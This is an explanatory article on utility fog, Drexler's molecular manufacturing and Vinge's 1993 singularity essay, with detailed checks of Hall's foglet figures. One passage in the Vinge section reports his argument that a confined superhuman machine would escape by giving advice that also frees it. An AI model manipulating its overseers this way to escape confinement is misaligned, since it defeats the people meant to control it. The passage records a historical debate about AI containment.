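# Utility fog and other nanotechnology visions of abundance and immortality after the singularity

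## Molecular nanotechnology, the singularity and the origin of utility fog

Utility fog is a proposed material made of microscopic robots called foglets. Each foglet would have twelve arms to grip its neighbours, and would push, pull or let go under computer control. The fog could then act as a chair one moment and almost like empty air the next. J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist then at Rutgers University, published the design in 1993, but nobody has built a foglet.

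Utility fog belongs to a family of ideas about what might happen once machines can handle matter with atomic precision and think better than people. In the most hopeful versions, goods cost almost nothing and death becomes optional. These hopes draw on two bodies of thought, one about manufacturing and one about intelligence. Both were on the programme of a NASA conference in March 1993.

### Terms and scales

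Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way to build large products using machines that place reactive molecules exactly where a design calls for them. The basic operation is mechanosynthesis, the making or breaking of chemical bonds by mechanically moving molecules into position. A machine would hold a reactive molecule and bring it into contact with one chosen spot. In ordinary solution chemistry, by contrast, molecules collide at random, and the chemist picks conditions under which enough of the collisions give the desired product.

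K. Eric Drexler, the American engineer who did most to develop molecular nanotechnology, calls it "mechanically guided chemistry" in his undated essay *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*. The machine restricts how the molecules can move, and they bond through normal chemistry. Drexler insists that this does not mean picking up single atoms with tiny fingers.

An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that would do this work and could also build copies of itself. Each assembler would handle only a few molecules at a time, so making a product as big as a chair would require an enormous number of them working in parallel. That many assemblers would be affordable only if other machines made them.

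An atom is a few tenths of a nanometre across, and a nanometre is a billionth of a metre. A typical human cell is around 10 microns across, or a hundredth of a millimetre, so a row of very roughly fifty thousand atoms would span it. A human hair is 50 to 100 microns thick. A foglet with its arms extended would be about as wide as a thick hair, and its central body would be about the size of a cell.

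A foglet is far larger than an assembler and is a different sort of machine. It could not do chemistry or reproduce, so specialised factories would have to make it.

Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all intellectual work. The singularity is a predicted point after which machines more intelligent than people drive change too fast for people to foresee. Uploading means copying the working structure of a brain into a computer so that the person continues there, if it is the same person. In an interview for io9's *Why “utility fogs” could be the technology that changes the world*, Hall imagined an uploaded mind moving into a cloud of foglets and taking any shape it liked, and said that this would be his own first choice.

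### From Feynman's talk to *Nanosystems*

Accounts of molecular nanotechnology usually start with "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom", a talk that the physicist Richard Feynman gave to the American Physical Society on 29 December 1959. Feynman argued that no law of physics forbids people from arranging matter atom by atom, and he imagined machines that build smaller machines, which in turn build even smaller ones. He did not offer a detailed design.

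Drexler's 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* started instead from living cells, which already run on molecular machines, namely proteins. Drexler reasoned that the ability to design new proteins "will open a path to the fabrication of devices to complex atomic specifications". Designed proteins would form machinery that positions reactive groups precisely, and that machinery could build better machinery from tougher materials. Chemists could not yet design such proteins in 1981, and by Drexler's own account, progress was disappointing for forty years, until machine learning improved it.

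In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler brought the idea to general readers, describing assemblers, the wealth and medicine they might bring, and the danger of replicators running out of control. Meanwhile, experimenters had begun to reach the atomic scale with the scanning tunnelling microscope, a new instrument that moves a very fine tip over a surface. In April 1990 Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer of IBM reported that they had used one to put individual xenon atoms where they wanted them. The experiment demonstrated control over single atoms, but it did not amount to building a machine part, because the atoms sat on an extremely cold metal surface and formed no strong bonds.

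*Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of Drexler's MIT dissertation, is the technical foundation for most of what followed. It contains calculations on how heat would shake molecular parts, how gears and bearings of that size would perform, and how a manufacturing system might fit together. Drexler's method, which he calls exploratory engineering, uses known physics to show that a device is possible before anyone can build it. *Nanosystems* also replaces the free-standing, self-copying assemblers of *Engines of Creation* with something closer to a factory, in which parts move past molecular tools fixed in place. Later writers call a desktop version of this a nanofactory.

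### Hall's seat belt

Hall described utility fog in two texts. *Utility fog: A universal physical substance* (1993) is the technical paper, and *Utility Fog: The Stuff that Dreams Are Made Of* (1993) is a popular account. The popular account refers readers to a book published in 1996, so Hall must have revised at least part of it after 1993.

According to the popular account, the idea came to Hall on the drive to work, when he noticed his seat belt and wondered how good a seat belt nanotechnology could make. Cars protect passengers by crumpling, which gives the body more distance to slow down. A cabin as roomy as a living room could provide that distance without wrecking the car if it were filled with something like the fitted foam in an instrument case. The foam would have to be imperceptible until the crash. Hall's answer was to make it from robots that grip one another and move out of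 the way when a passenger moves.

The fog is therefore Hall's invention, although Drexler's name often comes up with it. Hall took his assumptions about motors and onboard computers from Drexler's *Nanosystems*. He originally designed the foglets to be smaller than the wavelength of light, hoping that the fog would be transparent, but Drexler and others persuaded him that so many foglets would still scatter light and look like a cloud.

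Utility fog depends on Drexler's ideas for its manufacturing as well as its components. Hall estimated that filling an average house would take about a quadrillion fine-grained foglets, and that each would have to cost less than $0.00000000001, or a billionth of a cent. Even at that price, the foglets for one house would cost $10,000. He thought that engineers could already build crude foglets a foot across, but at a hopelessly high price. So even if every claim about how the swarm behaves is right, the fog would be unaffordable without some form of manufacturing in which machines build more machines.

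Writers date the invention of utility fog to 1989 or 1993. The earlier date seems to come from Wikipedia's discussion page *Talk:Utility fog*, where an editor reported in 2019 having found a 1989 post by Hall on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. The editor did not quote the post. Hall's *Curriculum Vitae* lists no publication on the fog before 1993. The published design also draws on a 1992 book, so it cannot have existed in that form in 1989. The idea may well go back to 1989, but 1993 is the earliest documented date.

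Hall acknowledged that the general idea was not his alone. He traced it to 1930s science fiction, in which a shapeless alien that could take any form was a stock character, and mentioned the film *Terminator 2* (1991), whose villain is made of liquid metal. He added that almost everyone in nanotechnology had thought about some shape-changing material.

His references omit a related but more academic idea. In 1991 Tommaso Toffoli and Norman Margolus of MIT used the phrase "programmable matter" for a mass of small computing elements, arranged in space, that a user could program to imitate a physical system. This was a kind of computer, and its elements had no arms, unlike the robots in utility fog. The phrase later came to cover robotic materials as well, including utility fog.

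### Vinge at the same conference

The conference was Vision-21, which NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute held at a Holiday Inn in Westlake, Ohio, on 30 and 31 March 1993. The proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993), list Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer at San Diego State University, as one of four invited keynote speakers, and Hall's paper as a contributed poster. Vinge's singularity essay begins on page 11 and Hall's paper on page 115.

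NASA's name on the cover should not count as much of an endorsement of either. The organisers wanted "speculative far-term concepts", and the poster printed just before Hall's is a plan to colonise the galaxy that includes a section on reverse-engineering UFOs.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that people would have the means to create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based the forecast mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He saw four possible routes: a computer might become intelligent, a large network might become intelligent, people might merge so closely with their computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain.

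Vinge's argument centers on a feedback loop that he took from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good had defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Vinge compared the change with the arrival of human beings. Natural selection tests an invention through the survival or death of the animals that have it, whereas people can test ideas in their heads, thousands of times faster. Machines would speed up this testing again, so developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would probably come within the next century.

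Vinge called this point a singularity because existing models of the future stop working there. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had already recalled John von Neumann speaking in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in human history, though von Neumann seems to have meant faster progress of the ordinary technical kind. Vinge himself had written about the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, an article that he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at it in print. For Vinge, a singularity required superhuman minds, and a world of free goods without them would not have qualified. He wrote that without such minds there would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

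Vinge allowed that the singularity might never happen. If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Progress would then level off, because nobody could automate the design work needed to continue it. But if the singularity was possible, he thought no government could stop it, because each step towards it offered too great a military and commercial advantage.

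Vinge admired Drexler's insight into how far technology could go but disagreed with him on this point. Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could use their results safely. Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free.

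He considered outcomes ranging from human extinction to immortality, and had doubts even about immortality. He thought a mind that never grew would repeat itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually have little in common with the person it started as.

Vinge's essay mentions molecular nanotechnology only in passing and does not include it among the four routes. Hall wrote that the only major breakthrough the fog required was "nanotechnology itself", and he did not mention a superintelligence to design it. Neither argument depended on the other, but later writers, above all Ray Kurzweil, combined them.

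### Tennis rackets

In the years after the conference, the word "nanotechnology" came to refer less to Drexler's machines. The Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi had used it in 1974 for extremely precise machining, before Drexler made it famous in a more ambitious sense. From 2000 the United States government funded research under the same name on a large scale, and most of that work concerned powders, coatings, fibres and other materials with very small features. *A tiny robot swarm*, an April 2005 article in the Christian Science Monitor, put the number of "nanotech-based" products on the market at about 475. Its examples were products such as tennis rackets and bottles, not the robots of its title.

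Drexler says that the term "nanotechnology" "got hijacked" to fund nanomaterials. He has a stake in the dispute, and Taniguchi's earlier use of the term weakens any claim to ownership, but the confusion is real. A manufacturer can stiffen a racket with tiny fibres from an ordinary industrial process that involves no mechanosynthesis, so sales and budgets for "nanotechnology" are very weak evidence that anyone is closer to building an assembler. Drexler now writes of "generative nanotechnologies" and "atomically precise mass fabrication" to keep the subjects apart.

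### Possible, built, soon

Enthusiasts and critics of these machines often fail to address each other's arguments because they have different claims in mind. The most modest claim is that physics and chemistry permit the machines and that they would work roughly as their designers describe. Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems* address this claim, and a critic can attack it by finding a required reaction that would not occur or a part that would not hold together.

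Even if such machines are possible, people may not build them. Many possible things never get made, because there is no affordable way to make them or because something cheaper does the job. Hall told io9 that the hardware would be the easy part of the fog and that the software would be "tremendously expensive", so somebody would have to want the fog enough to pay for it.

The boldest claim is that people will build them soon, and supporting it requires an argument about how fast the technology will develop. In the same interview, Hall expected utility fog around 2030 and no later than 2040. Drexler is more cautious. He believes that AI has removed the obstacle that held up protein design, but he still sees a long chain of developments ahead, with several generations of materials and devices between designed proteins and the factories he has in mind. Vinge's feedback loop would shorten any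 such schedule if the delay comes from the thinking rather than the laboratory work.

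## How utility fog is meant to work

Hall promised that with a seat belt made of fog, you could take a 100-mph impact "without messing your hair". The fog would have to let the passenger move as freely as in air nearly all the time but, in a crash, take hold of the whole body within a few hundredths of a second.

This is too generous. 100 mph is about 45 metres per second, and Hall did not want the car to crumple, so the passenger has to slow down entirely within the cabin. A passenger who slows evenly over two metres decelerates at about 500 metres per second squared (the speed squared, divided by twice the distance), or roughly 50 times gravity. In 1954 John Stapp, a US Air Force doctor, rode a rocket sled to a stop at about 46 times gravity and survived with burst blood vessels in both eyes. Reducing the deceleration to 20 times gravity would take about five metres of cabin.

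Fog would still make a better seat belt than a strap, because it would spread the load over the whole body and use all the available room. It would also be strong enough, since the load in this crash is about 10 pounds per square inch (psi) and Hall's fog is supposed to bear 1,000.

### Twelve arms and a small body

The foglet's body is a rough sphere 10 microns across, with twelve arms that are each 5 microns thick and 50 microns long. Each arm telescopes and swivels on a joint where it meets the body, but has no elbow. The hand at its end can rotate. The hand is a hexagon with fingers on three alternate sides, so two hands can mesh in a six-fingered grip.

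Two arms joined this way make one straight, stiff rod, which carries only pushes and pulls along its length. The grip also closes an electrical connection. Hall told Gizmodo that linked foglets would form a physical network to "distribute power and communications". His drawings also show an optical line for data running down each arm.

At rest, each foglet grips the arms of twelve neighbours, in the same arrangement as stacked oranges. The linked arms form an octet truss, a framework of tetrahedrons and octahedrons that Hall credits to Buckminster Fuller.

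Each foglet has 12 arms, which link with those of other foglets to form an octet truss. This takes fewer strong motors than the simpler grid of cubes that six arms would make. A square of hinged bars folds flat when something pushes on its corner, but a triangle does not. A cubic fog would therefore need strong motors to hold each arm at the right angle as well as to extend it. Hall counts three per arm, or 18 per foglet. In the octet truss, the triangles hold the angles, so each arm needs only one strong motor, for extending and retracting, and the total is 12. The other motors only have to move the arm while it is unattached, and brakes lock its joints once it connects to another arm.

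The extra arms also allow foglets to let go of some neighbours and reach for others without the structure losing its rigidity. A three-dimensional framework of hinged rods needs about three rods per joint to be rigid, a rule that goes back to James Clerk Maxwell. Utility fog has six rods per foglet, because each foglet has twelve arms and each rod is shared between two foglets. A cubic grid has exactly three, with none to spare. It would also be much stiffer along its axes than along its diagonals, whereas Hall wanted a material that responds in much the same way in every direction.

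Most designs for molecular machines use diamond or a similar material. Hall rejected this for the outside of the foglet because fog exposes a huge surface to air, and carbon burns. In his paper for the NASA conference, he warned that diamond fog would be a "fuel-air explosive". His foglet has an aluminium oxide shell, with a vacuum inside to protect the delicate parts. A flame would destroy the foglets it touched, but he reasoned that the fire could not spread as long as vaporising a shell takes more energy than burning the carbon parts inside releases. He did not count the hydrogen fuel that each foglet also carries.

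### Programs for wood, water and air

Each foglet can sense the force along each of its arms, and the fog's behaviour as a material depends on how the foglets are programmed to respond. Hall gives four cases:

- For a soft solid, an arm extends when something stretches it and retracts when something compresses it.
- For a hard but brittle solid, an arm resists any change up to a set force, and then lets go.
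- For a liquid, the arms give way to whatever forces act on them, but the foglet keeps their total length constant. An arm that reaches its limit lets go and grabs another that is coming into reach.
- For a gas, the total length of the arms is allowed to change with the total force on them.

If the foglets hold the total length of their arms constant, the fog's volume stays roughly constant, so it flows like water and does not compress. Without that constraint, it can be compressed like air. Foglets can also use their motors to help or resist a movement, and Hall thought this would let the same fog feel like anything from molasses to a near vacuum.

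A solid object can then appear through a change of software. At a set moment, the foglets in a chair-shaped region stop running the program for air and start running the one for wood. Hall calls this the "Fog" mode and compares it to a television, where a picture moves across the screen while the pixels stay in place. A fog chair likewise slides across the room as a pattern passed between stationary foglets. Hall also describes a "naive" mode, in which each robot belongs to a particular object and has a fixed place in it, like a cell in a body. A coffee table that rearranges itself into a different coffee table would work in this mode.

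The fog has to flow around people, because they are physical bodies rather than patterns of foglets. Foglets that stand in for empty space constantly simulate how the air there would move, and move accordingly. Hall's fog has a density of 0.2 grams per cubic centimetre, about 170 times that of air. A passive fluid of that density would resist a person moving at walking pace with a force of roughly 140 newtons, about the weight of a 14-kilogram load. The fog must cancel nearly all of that force by moving out of the way in front of the person and closing up again behind.

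If utility fog worked as intended, a person inside it would have the powers Hall lists as creation, levitation, manipulation, teleportation and shape-shifting. Objects would appear on command and float about, and the person could bend a real steel bar from across the room. Teleportation would work like a very good telephone call, in which two friends set their houses to the same pattern and each meets a fog copy of the other that follows every movement. Shape-shifting would mean steering a fog puppet while the surroundings change scale to match.

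The strength figures support the more physical of these claims. Holding up a human body takes well under 1 psi. Bending an ordinary steel rod a centimetre thick takes a few hundred newtons, and a fingernail-sized patch of fog at 1,000 psi could exert that much force.

Hall acknowledged several limits. Fog could not be a drill bit, though it could wear a hole in wood by sanding it. It could not be a parachute, which needs great strength in very little material. A fog fire would warm the skin from a few feet away, but a hand in the flames would feel no hotter. Because foglets cannot do chemistry, eating fog food would be like eating sand.

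### Layers that walk

When fog changes shape, it moves in sheets one foglet thick. Each foglet uses six arms to hold its neighbors in the same sheet and the other six to walk hand over hand across the sheets above and below. At any moment, about half of the arms between two moving sheets are gripping, so Hall expects the fog to keep only about 500 psi of its 1,000 psi strength across the direction of flow.

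Each sheet moves a little faster than the one beneath it, and the differences add up. In Hall's popular account, neighbouring sheets can differ in speed by up to 5 metres per second. With a hundred sheets to the centimetre, the top of a slab one centimetre thick could travel at 500 metres per second relative to the bottom, which is faster than sound. The figure in the NASA paper is 10 metres per second between sheets, based on a motor that turns a billion times a second, gears that reduce that a hundredfold, and a screw inside the arm that moves it one micron per turn.

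At that speed an arm has to grip and release up to 100,000 times a second, and Hall makes an arithmetic error in arguing that a computer could keep up. Controllers of his day ran at about 10 million cycles a second and directed about 10 robot movements a second, or a million cycles per movement. He then says that a computer running at a billion cycles a second could direct 10,000 movements a second, but the same ratio gives only 1,000. The error probably doesn't affect his conclusion, since 10,000 cycles should be plenty for a simple instruction to move an arm to a point, and Hall himself says that a million is not strictly necessary.

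Sending messages through the fog is a more serious problem. Hall found that if each foglet received a packet of data, read it and passed it on, information would cross the fog at 50 metres per second, or 110 mph. Information about a 100-mph crash would travel only slightly faster than the car, taking 40 milliseconds to cross a two-metre cabin in a crash that lasts perhaps a tenth of a second. Hall proposed setting up direct optical paths through many foglets at once, which ought to be far faster, but he did not work out how to maintain those paths while foglets keep changing which neighbours they are connected to.

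Hall also left open how the fog would be controlled. A cubic inch of fog is a network of 16 million processors, and he called central control of such a network "hopelessly inadequate". In one sentence, he suggested a possible solution called "agoric" control, in which programs bargain for resources as traders do in a market.

### Ninety tonnes of fog

The popular account's figures for a foglet's weight (about 20 micrograms) and number of atoms (about 5 quadrillion) cannot both be true. The atoms in aluminium oxide have an average mass of about 20 atomic units, so 5 quadrillion of them weigh 0.17 micrograms. The bulk density gives a similar weight. A cubic centimetre holds about a million foglets and weighs 0.2 grams, so each foglet weighs about 0.2 micrograms, or 0.14 if they pack with their centres exactly 100 microns apart.

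A foglet weighs about 0.15 micrograms, so the printed weight of 20 micrograms is more than a hundred times too high. Fog made of foglets that heavy would be denser than gold. The error looks like a misplaced decimal point, and nothing else in the design depends on the figure.

Hall's dimensions also conflict with his density, and this mismatch matters more. At the sizes he states, the body and twelve arms would fill between 1 and 2 per cent of the foglet's share of space, but he gives 3 per cent in the popular account and 10 per cent in the NASA paper. Even if every part were solid aluminium oxide, a foglet with these dimensions would weigh only about 0.05 micrograms. Either the arms are much thicker than he says, or the fog is lighter than he says and probably weaker too. The calculations below use his density.

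Filling a house of 450 cubic metres (about 180 square metres of floor with 2.5-metre ceilings) would take around half a quadrillion foglets, so Hall's round figure of a quadrillion (10^15) for an average house is right to within a factor of about two. The fog would weigh 90 tonnes, or half a tonne per square metre of floor. Builders usually design house floors for about 200 kilograms per square metre, so the fog would have to carry its own weight down to the ground.

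At Hall's target of $10^-11 per foglet, or roughly $70 a tonne, the fog for this house would cost about half of his $10,000. Plain aluminium oxide powder, the main ingredient, usually sells for several hundred dollars a tonne, so the finished foglets would have to cost less than their main ingredient does today.

### Power and heat

If every arm movement used up its energy, fog moving under full load would consume 700 kilowatts per cubic centimetre, by Hall's estimate. He compares this with a .45 cartridge just after the trigger is pulled and says "it just won't do". His arithmetic is right, since the result is his figure for the fog's full strength, 1,000 psi, multiplied by his figure for its full rate of flow.

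In the NASA paper, Hall answers that the fog would recover nearly all of this energy. While some arms push, others are pushed, and the motors in the pushed arms can work as generators. The energy used and the energy recovered do not balance at every instant, so each foglet stores a little energy as hydrogen. It burns some when it runs short of energy and splits water to make more when it has a surplus. Hall assumes that the motors lose only about 10 parts per million of the energy. He says that on this assumption, fog carrying the Empire State Building around would give off less than a watt per cubic centimetre.

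That figure also checks out, but a watt per cubic centimetre is a megawatt per cubic metre, and the figure assumes that the motors lose only 10 parts in a million of the energy. With motors that were 99 per cent efficient, which would be very good by present standards, the loss would be a thousand times greater. Hall gives no figure for the hydrogen, saying only that engineers will by then understand the process well. Existing equipment loses more than half of the energy in turning electricity into hydrogen and back, and a foglet might do this thousands of times a second.

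A smaller problem concerns air resistance. Hall estimates that drag on the waving arms uses a few watts per square metre for each moving layer, but he assumes the arms move at 1 metre per second, while the top speed he gives is 10 metres per second. The power used by this kind of drag rises with the square of the speed, so at that speed the figure should be about a hundred times higher.

Fog that moves gently would avoid most of these losses, but its computers would use power even when the fog was still. Hall assumed processors that execute a billion instructions a second in each cubic micron, an idea he took from Drexler's "rod logic", in which tiny sliding rods block or release one another in place of electrical switches. Freitas (1999) reports in *Nanomedicine, Volume I* that Drexler's benchmark design has a million logic gates, performs about a billion operations a second, and uses about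 60 nanowatts.

With one of those running constantly in every foglet, the 450-cubic-metre house would draw around 30 megawatts, and a full quadrillion foglets would draw 60. An ordinary household averages about one kilowatt. Cleverer logic would not obviously reduce this demand, because according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, Drexler's design already saves energy by undoing its steps instead of erasing their results. This cuts the loss per gate from about 0.7 to 0.003 of the basic unit of heat energy.

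Hall had in mind a processor with 10,000 gates instead of a million, and he estimated that it would use "a few nanowatts". This seems fair, provided that the memory shrinks along with the gates, which account for only about 13 of the 60 nanowatts. He saw that this was still too much, since a few nanowatts per foglet add up to a few kilowatts per cubic metre, and he described the necessary cooling as "between substantial and heroic". For the house, the total is between one and two megawatts.

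Hall's solution is to put the computers on standby whenever the fog stands still. To use no more power than an ordinary household, the house would need each processor to be active only about a thousandth of the time. That seems quite possible for fog imitating a wall or a table. But most of a house is air, and in the same paper the foglets that imitate air run their simulation constantly. Perhaps they could check a still room only occasionally and become fully active when somebody walks through, but Hall does not say. He also hoped to use idle foglets as a giant shared computer, which would generate the heat that standby is meant to prevent.

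Where the fog does a lot of work in one place, it would cool itself by pumping air through channels that widen and narrow, as a refrigerator compresses and expands its fluid. This would only move the heat elsewhere, so a megawatt of heat would still have to leave the house.

### Breathing, seeing and blackouts

People most often asked Hall whether the fog would turn into "gray goo", a mass of machines that copy themselves without limit. His answer, that foglets cannot copy themselves, is convincing. Giving them that ability would complicate the design for no benefit, and they move with a precision of about a micron, which is thousands of times too coarse for placing atoms. The plans for building foglets stay in the factory. Assemblers would build them atom by atom in a vat of special chemicals, and Hall compares these assemblers with baker's yeast, which stops growing when the dough runs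 out.

Bad instructions are a more likely danger than copying. Fog that can bend steel from across a room can do the same to a person. Hall compared it with the machine in the film *Forbidden Planet*, which carries out its makers' unconscious wish to destroy one another. In the NASA paper, he proposed that the fog should act only on conscious, unequivocal commands, and that each person should have sole control of the foglets nearby. Two people's zones could merge only if both agreed. This might well prevent most assaults, as he hoped, but not if someone hacked the software, which he accepted would remain possible.

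Most of the space in the fog is still air, whether the foglets take up 3 per cent of it or 10, so breathing is less of a problem than it might seem. Hall suggested that the fog could either keep simulating air inside the lungs or leave a clear space around the face and fan fresh air into it. The clear space is much safer, because machines break. Hall gives no failure rate, but if one foglet in a million were broken in a house with half a quadrillion, there would be 500 million of them, or about 75 grams of hard mineral dust. He expects the fog to filter dust and pollen from the air, and it would need to filter out broken foglets too.

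Hall gave up on making the fog transparent and instead had the user wear holographic goggles or contact lenses that show a generated picture. By Hall's own dimensions for the robots, a ray of light would travel less than half a millimetre on average before it hit a robot's arm or body, whereas people can usually see for many metres in real fog. Settled snow is a better comparison, since it has about the same density and similarly small grains. Somebody who took off the goggles in a fog-filled room would see white, and no daylight would reach the far side of the room. The goggles answer the objection, but they also mean that all the fog's visual effects would be virtual reality and the fog itself would contribute only touch and force.

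In discussing power failure, Hall first considers what would happen if foglets let go and pulled in their arms when they lost power. They would fall as a very heavy dust and pack down into something like clay. In a room of 20 square metres, 10 tonnes of material would form a layer 25 to 50 centimetres deep, trapping anyone standing and burying anyone asleep.

Hall would guard against a power failure with reserves: hydrogen in every foglet, larger batteries scattered through the fog "like raisins in a pudding", and perhaps a generator for each person. If the supply failed, the fog in the room would withdraw to the walls and ceiling and lock itself there. The calculations support this plan. Foglets with their arms pulled in take up a fifth of the space, so they would cover the walls and ceiling to a depth of about 15 centimetres. Lifting all 10 tonnes into place would take at most the energy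 in about a gram of hydrogen. The plan would not help if a software fault stopped every foglet at once, a possibility Hall does not discuss.

### "Nanotechnology itself"

Hall writes that the one breakthrough the fog needs is the ability to build both molecular-sized arms, motors and gears and molecular-sized computers to control them. Nobody had built either when he wrote. In 1999 Freitas, who was sympathetic to the programme, described Drexler's rod-logic computer as perhaps the best characterised of its kind, "though not yet built".

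The performance figures are assumptions as well. The motors are assumed to deliver a milliwatt per cubic micron, so a volume of them the size of a sugar cube would produce a gigawatt, as much as a large power station. The screws in the arms should be "almost completely frictionless", according to one of the drawings, because their surfaces would be perfect to the atom. The shells need atomically precise aluminium oxide, although most of the designs Hall drew on used carbon.

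A foglet does not obviously need atomic precision to work. Chip factories routinely make features far smaller than its arms, but they cannot come close to Hall's target price. A standard silicon wafer 30 centimetres across has room for a single layer of about 7 million foglets. Even if processing a wafer cost only $1,000, each foglet would cost more than a hundredth of a cent, over ten million times the target. Hall therefore imagines specialised factories the size of a breadbox or a refrigerator, with trillions of assembly lines inside, and further machines to make the factories.

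Other advocates of molecular manufacturing have found that the proposal lacks detail. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper that sets out a molecular manufacturing factory, lists Hall's 1993 fog and Drexler's own scheme among those described in too little detail to estimate their "practical difficulty and utility".

Energy alone may cost more than Hall allows for a finished foglet. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* cites an estimate by Drexler that chemical processing by molecular machines would lose about 10^-18 joules per atom, at least for carbon-rich materials. If aluminium oxide is similar, making a foglet of 5 quadrillion atoms takes about 0.005 joules. With electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $1.4 × 10^-10, fourteen times Hall's figure for the whole robot. To meet that figure, he would need electricity at less than a cent per kilowatt-hour, or chemistry that wastes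 much less energy than Drexler expected.

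## The designers' case for material abundance

Hall's price of a billionth of a cent per foglet relied on a broader argument that Drexler had been making since the 1980s. If molecular machines can make more molecular machines, machinery stops being expensive, and almost any product should cost little more than its raw materials and energy. Robert Freitas, who wrote *Nanomedicine*, and Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who helped invent public-key cryptography, did much to turn this argument into figures. Freitas worked out what it would mean for prices and household budgets, and Merkle worked on how the machines would fit together into a factory.

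### Showing that a machine could exist

An ordinary engineer has to design something that existing tools can make and that people will choose to buy over rival products. Exploratory engineering drops both requirements and tries to show only that at least one workable design exists. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) explains the method using the example of rockets. In the early twentieth century nobody could build a large rocket, but engineers understood rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of a big aluminium structure fairly well. Those who studied the matter correctly concluded that a multistage chemical rocket could reach orbit.

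Without a prototype to expose mistakes, a designer has to allow for them. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler adds up the parts of a self-copying assembler and gets fewer than 150 million atoms. He then assumes a billion and ignores the added capability of the machine's extra arms, in a passage that Freitas and Merkle (2004) quote at length in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*. If the true figure were ten billion, copying would take ten times longer, but the machines would still multiply quickly.

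Margins like this protect a design against wrong quantities much better than against a missing step. Allowing for seven times too many atoms doesn't help if a necessary reaction does not occur or two parts stick together. The rocket engineers had an advantage because they could fire small rockets and test pieces of aluminium. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the calculations in *Nanosystems*, and Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, welcomed its report as the first competent judgement of his work in twenty years. But the committee had found no experiments that would let anyone reliably predict whether such systems could manufacture things, and it recommended doing some.

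Drexler leaves out dates on principle. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler describes his subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law" rather than what people will choose to do. An engineer can work out from physics whether a machine would run, but not whether anybody will pay for it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives the example of Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of mechanical computers. Historians proved his Difference Engine design sound by building a working version in 1991, more than a century after his death.

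Drexler has not always avoided predicting when nanotechnology will arrive. When Senator Al Gore asked him at a 1992 hearing, he answered that 15 years "would not be surprising" for major applications, according to Reason's *It's a Small, Small World*.

### Thirty-six doublings

The assembler in *Engines of Creation* is a box with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long. It reads instructions from a tape and adds a million atoms a second to whatever it is building. Drexler thought this speed modest because fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, and an arm fifty million times shorter than a human one should be able to move about fifty million times faster. For an arm that small, a million movements a second is like a person waving once a minute.

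An assembler made of a billion atoms, working at a million atoms a second, copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. Each copy also makes copies, so the number of assemblers doubles every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are 2^36 assemblers (over 68 billion), compared with the 36 copies that a single assembler would make working alone.

Fifty doublings would take just under 14 hours and give about a quadrillion copies, the number of foglets in Hall's average house. But foglets cannot copy themselves, so the assemblers that build them would have to do the doubling. At 5 quadrillion atoms per foglet, one assembler would need about 160 years to make one foglet. Filling the house in a day would take around 60 billion billion assemblers, or 66 doublings from a single assembler. If they were mostly carbon, they would together weigh a little over a tonne.

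The supplies have to double as well. According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a bacterium uses about 5 × 10^7 joules to build each kilogram of itself. Equally efficient assemblers would need about 25 megawatts to add the last half-tonne in 1,000 seconds. Freitas and Merkle's first assembler design would use roughly 80 to 300 times as much energy per kilogram, so it would need between 2 and 8 gigawatts, the output of a few large power stations. Copying overcomes the shortage of machines, but the last few doublings need a great deal of ordinary infrastructure.

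Farming gives some idea of how self-copying affects prices. A wheat plant is more intricate than any factory product, yet wheat is cheap because the plant's cells do most of the work of growing it and the seed grows its own machinery. The designers expect assemblers to make laptops cheap in the same way.

### From free assemblers to a factory

Drexler had given up on free-standing assemblers by 1992. He later called them "needlessly complex and inefficient", and his 1986 estimate suggests why. About 100 million of the assembler's 150 million atoms were in its computer, and every copy would need its own computer. Machines fixed in place in a factory can share instructions and power, and each needs to do only one job.

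The factory in *Nanosystems* weighs about a kilogram and makes a product of about the same mass, up to 20 centimetres across, in about an hour. In Freitas and Merkle's description, small organic molecules enter in solution, and molecular machinery sorts and orients them. They then pass through mills, where conveyor belts carry parts past tools that repeat the same operation. The mills build blocks up to about a micron across, which programmable arms join into larger and larger blocks. The process has ten stages in all, each with bigger and slower machines than the last.

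This arrangement, called convergent assembly, lets fast small machines do the enormous number of small jobs and leaves only a few to the slow large ones. Drexler gives the example of a car that robots assemble from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots have assembled from a thousand smaller pieces. Ten such levels would separate the car from its molecules. Merkle proposed a simpler layout in which every stage joins eight blocks into one that is twice as wide. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calculates that this takes about 30 stages to go from a nanometre to a metre.

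Drexler expected molecular tools to make about one mistake in a trillion operations, so that a large product would have "just a few atoms out of place". But a kilogram of carbon contains about 5 × 10^25 atoms, so at one atom per operation it would contain about 50 trillion mistakes. About one in six of the micron-sized blocks would have a flaw. The material would still be extraordinarily good, but a factory making computers would have to test its blocks and reject the bad ones, or use designs that tolerate a few defects.

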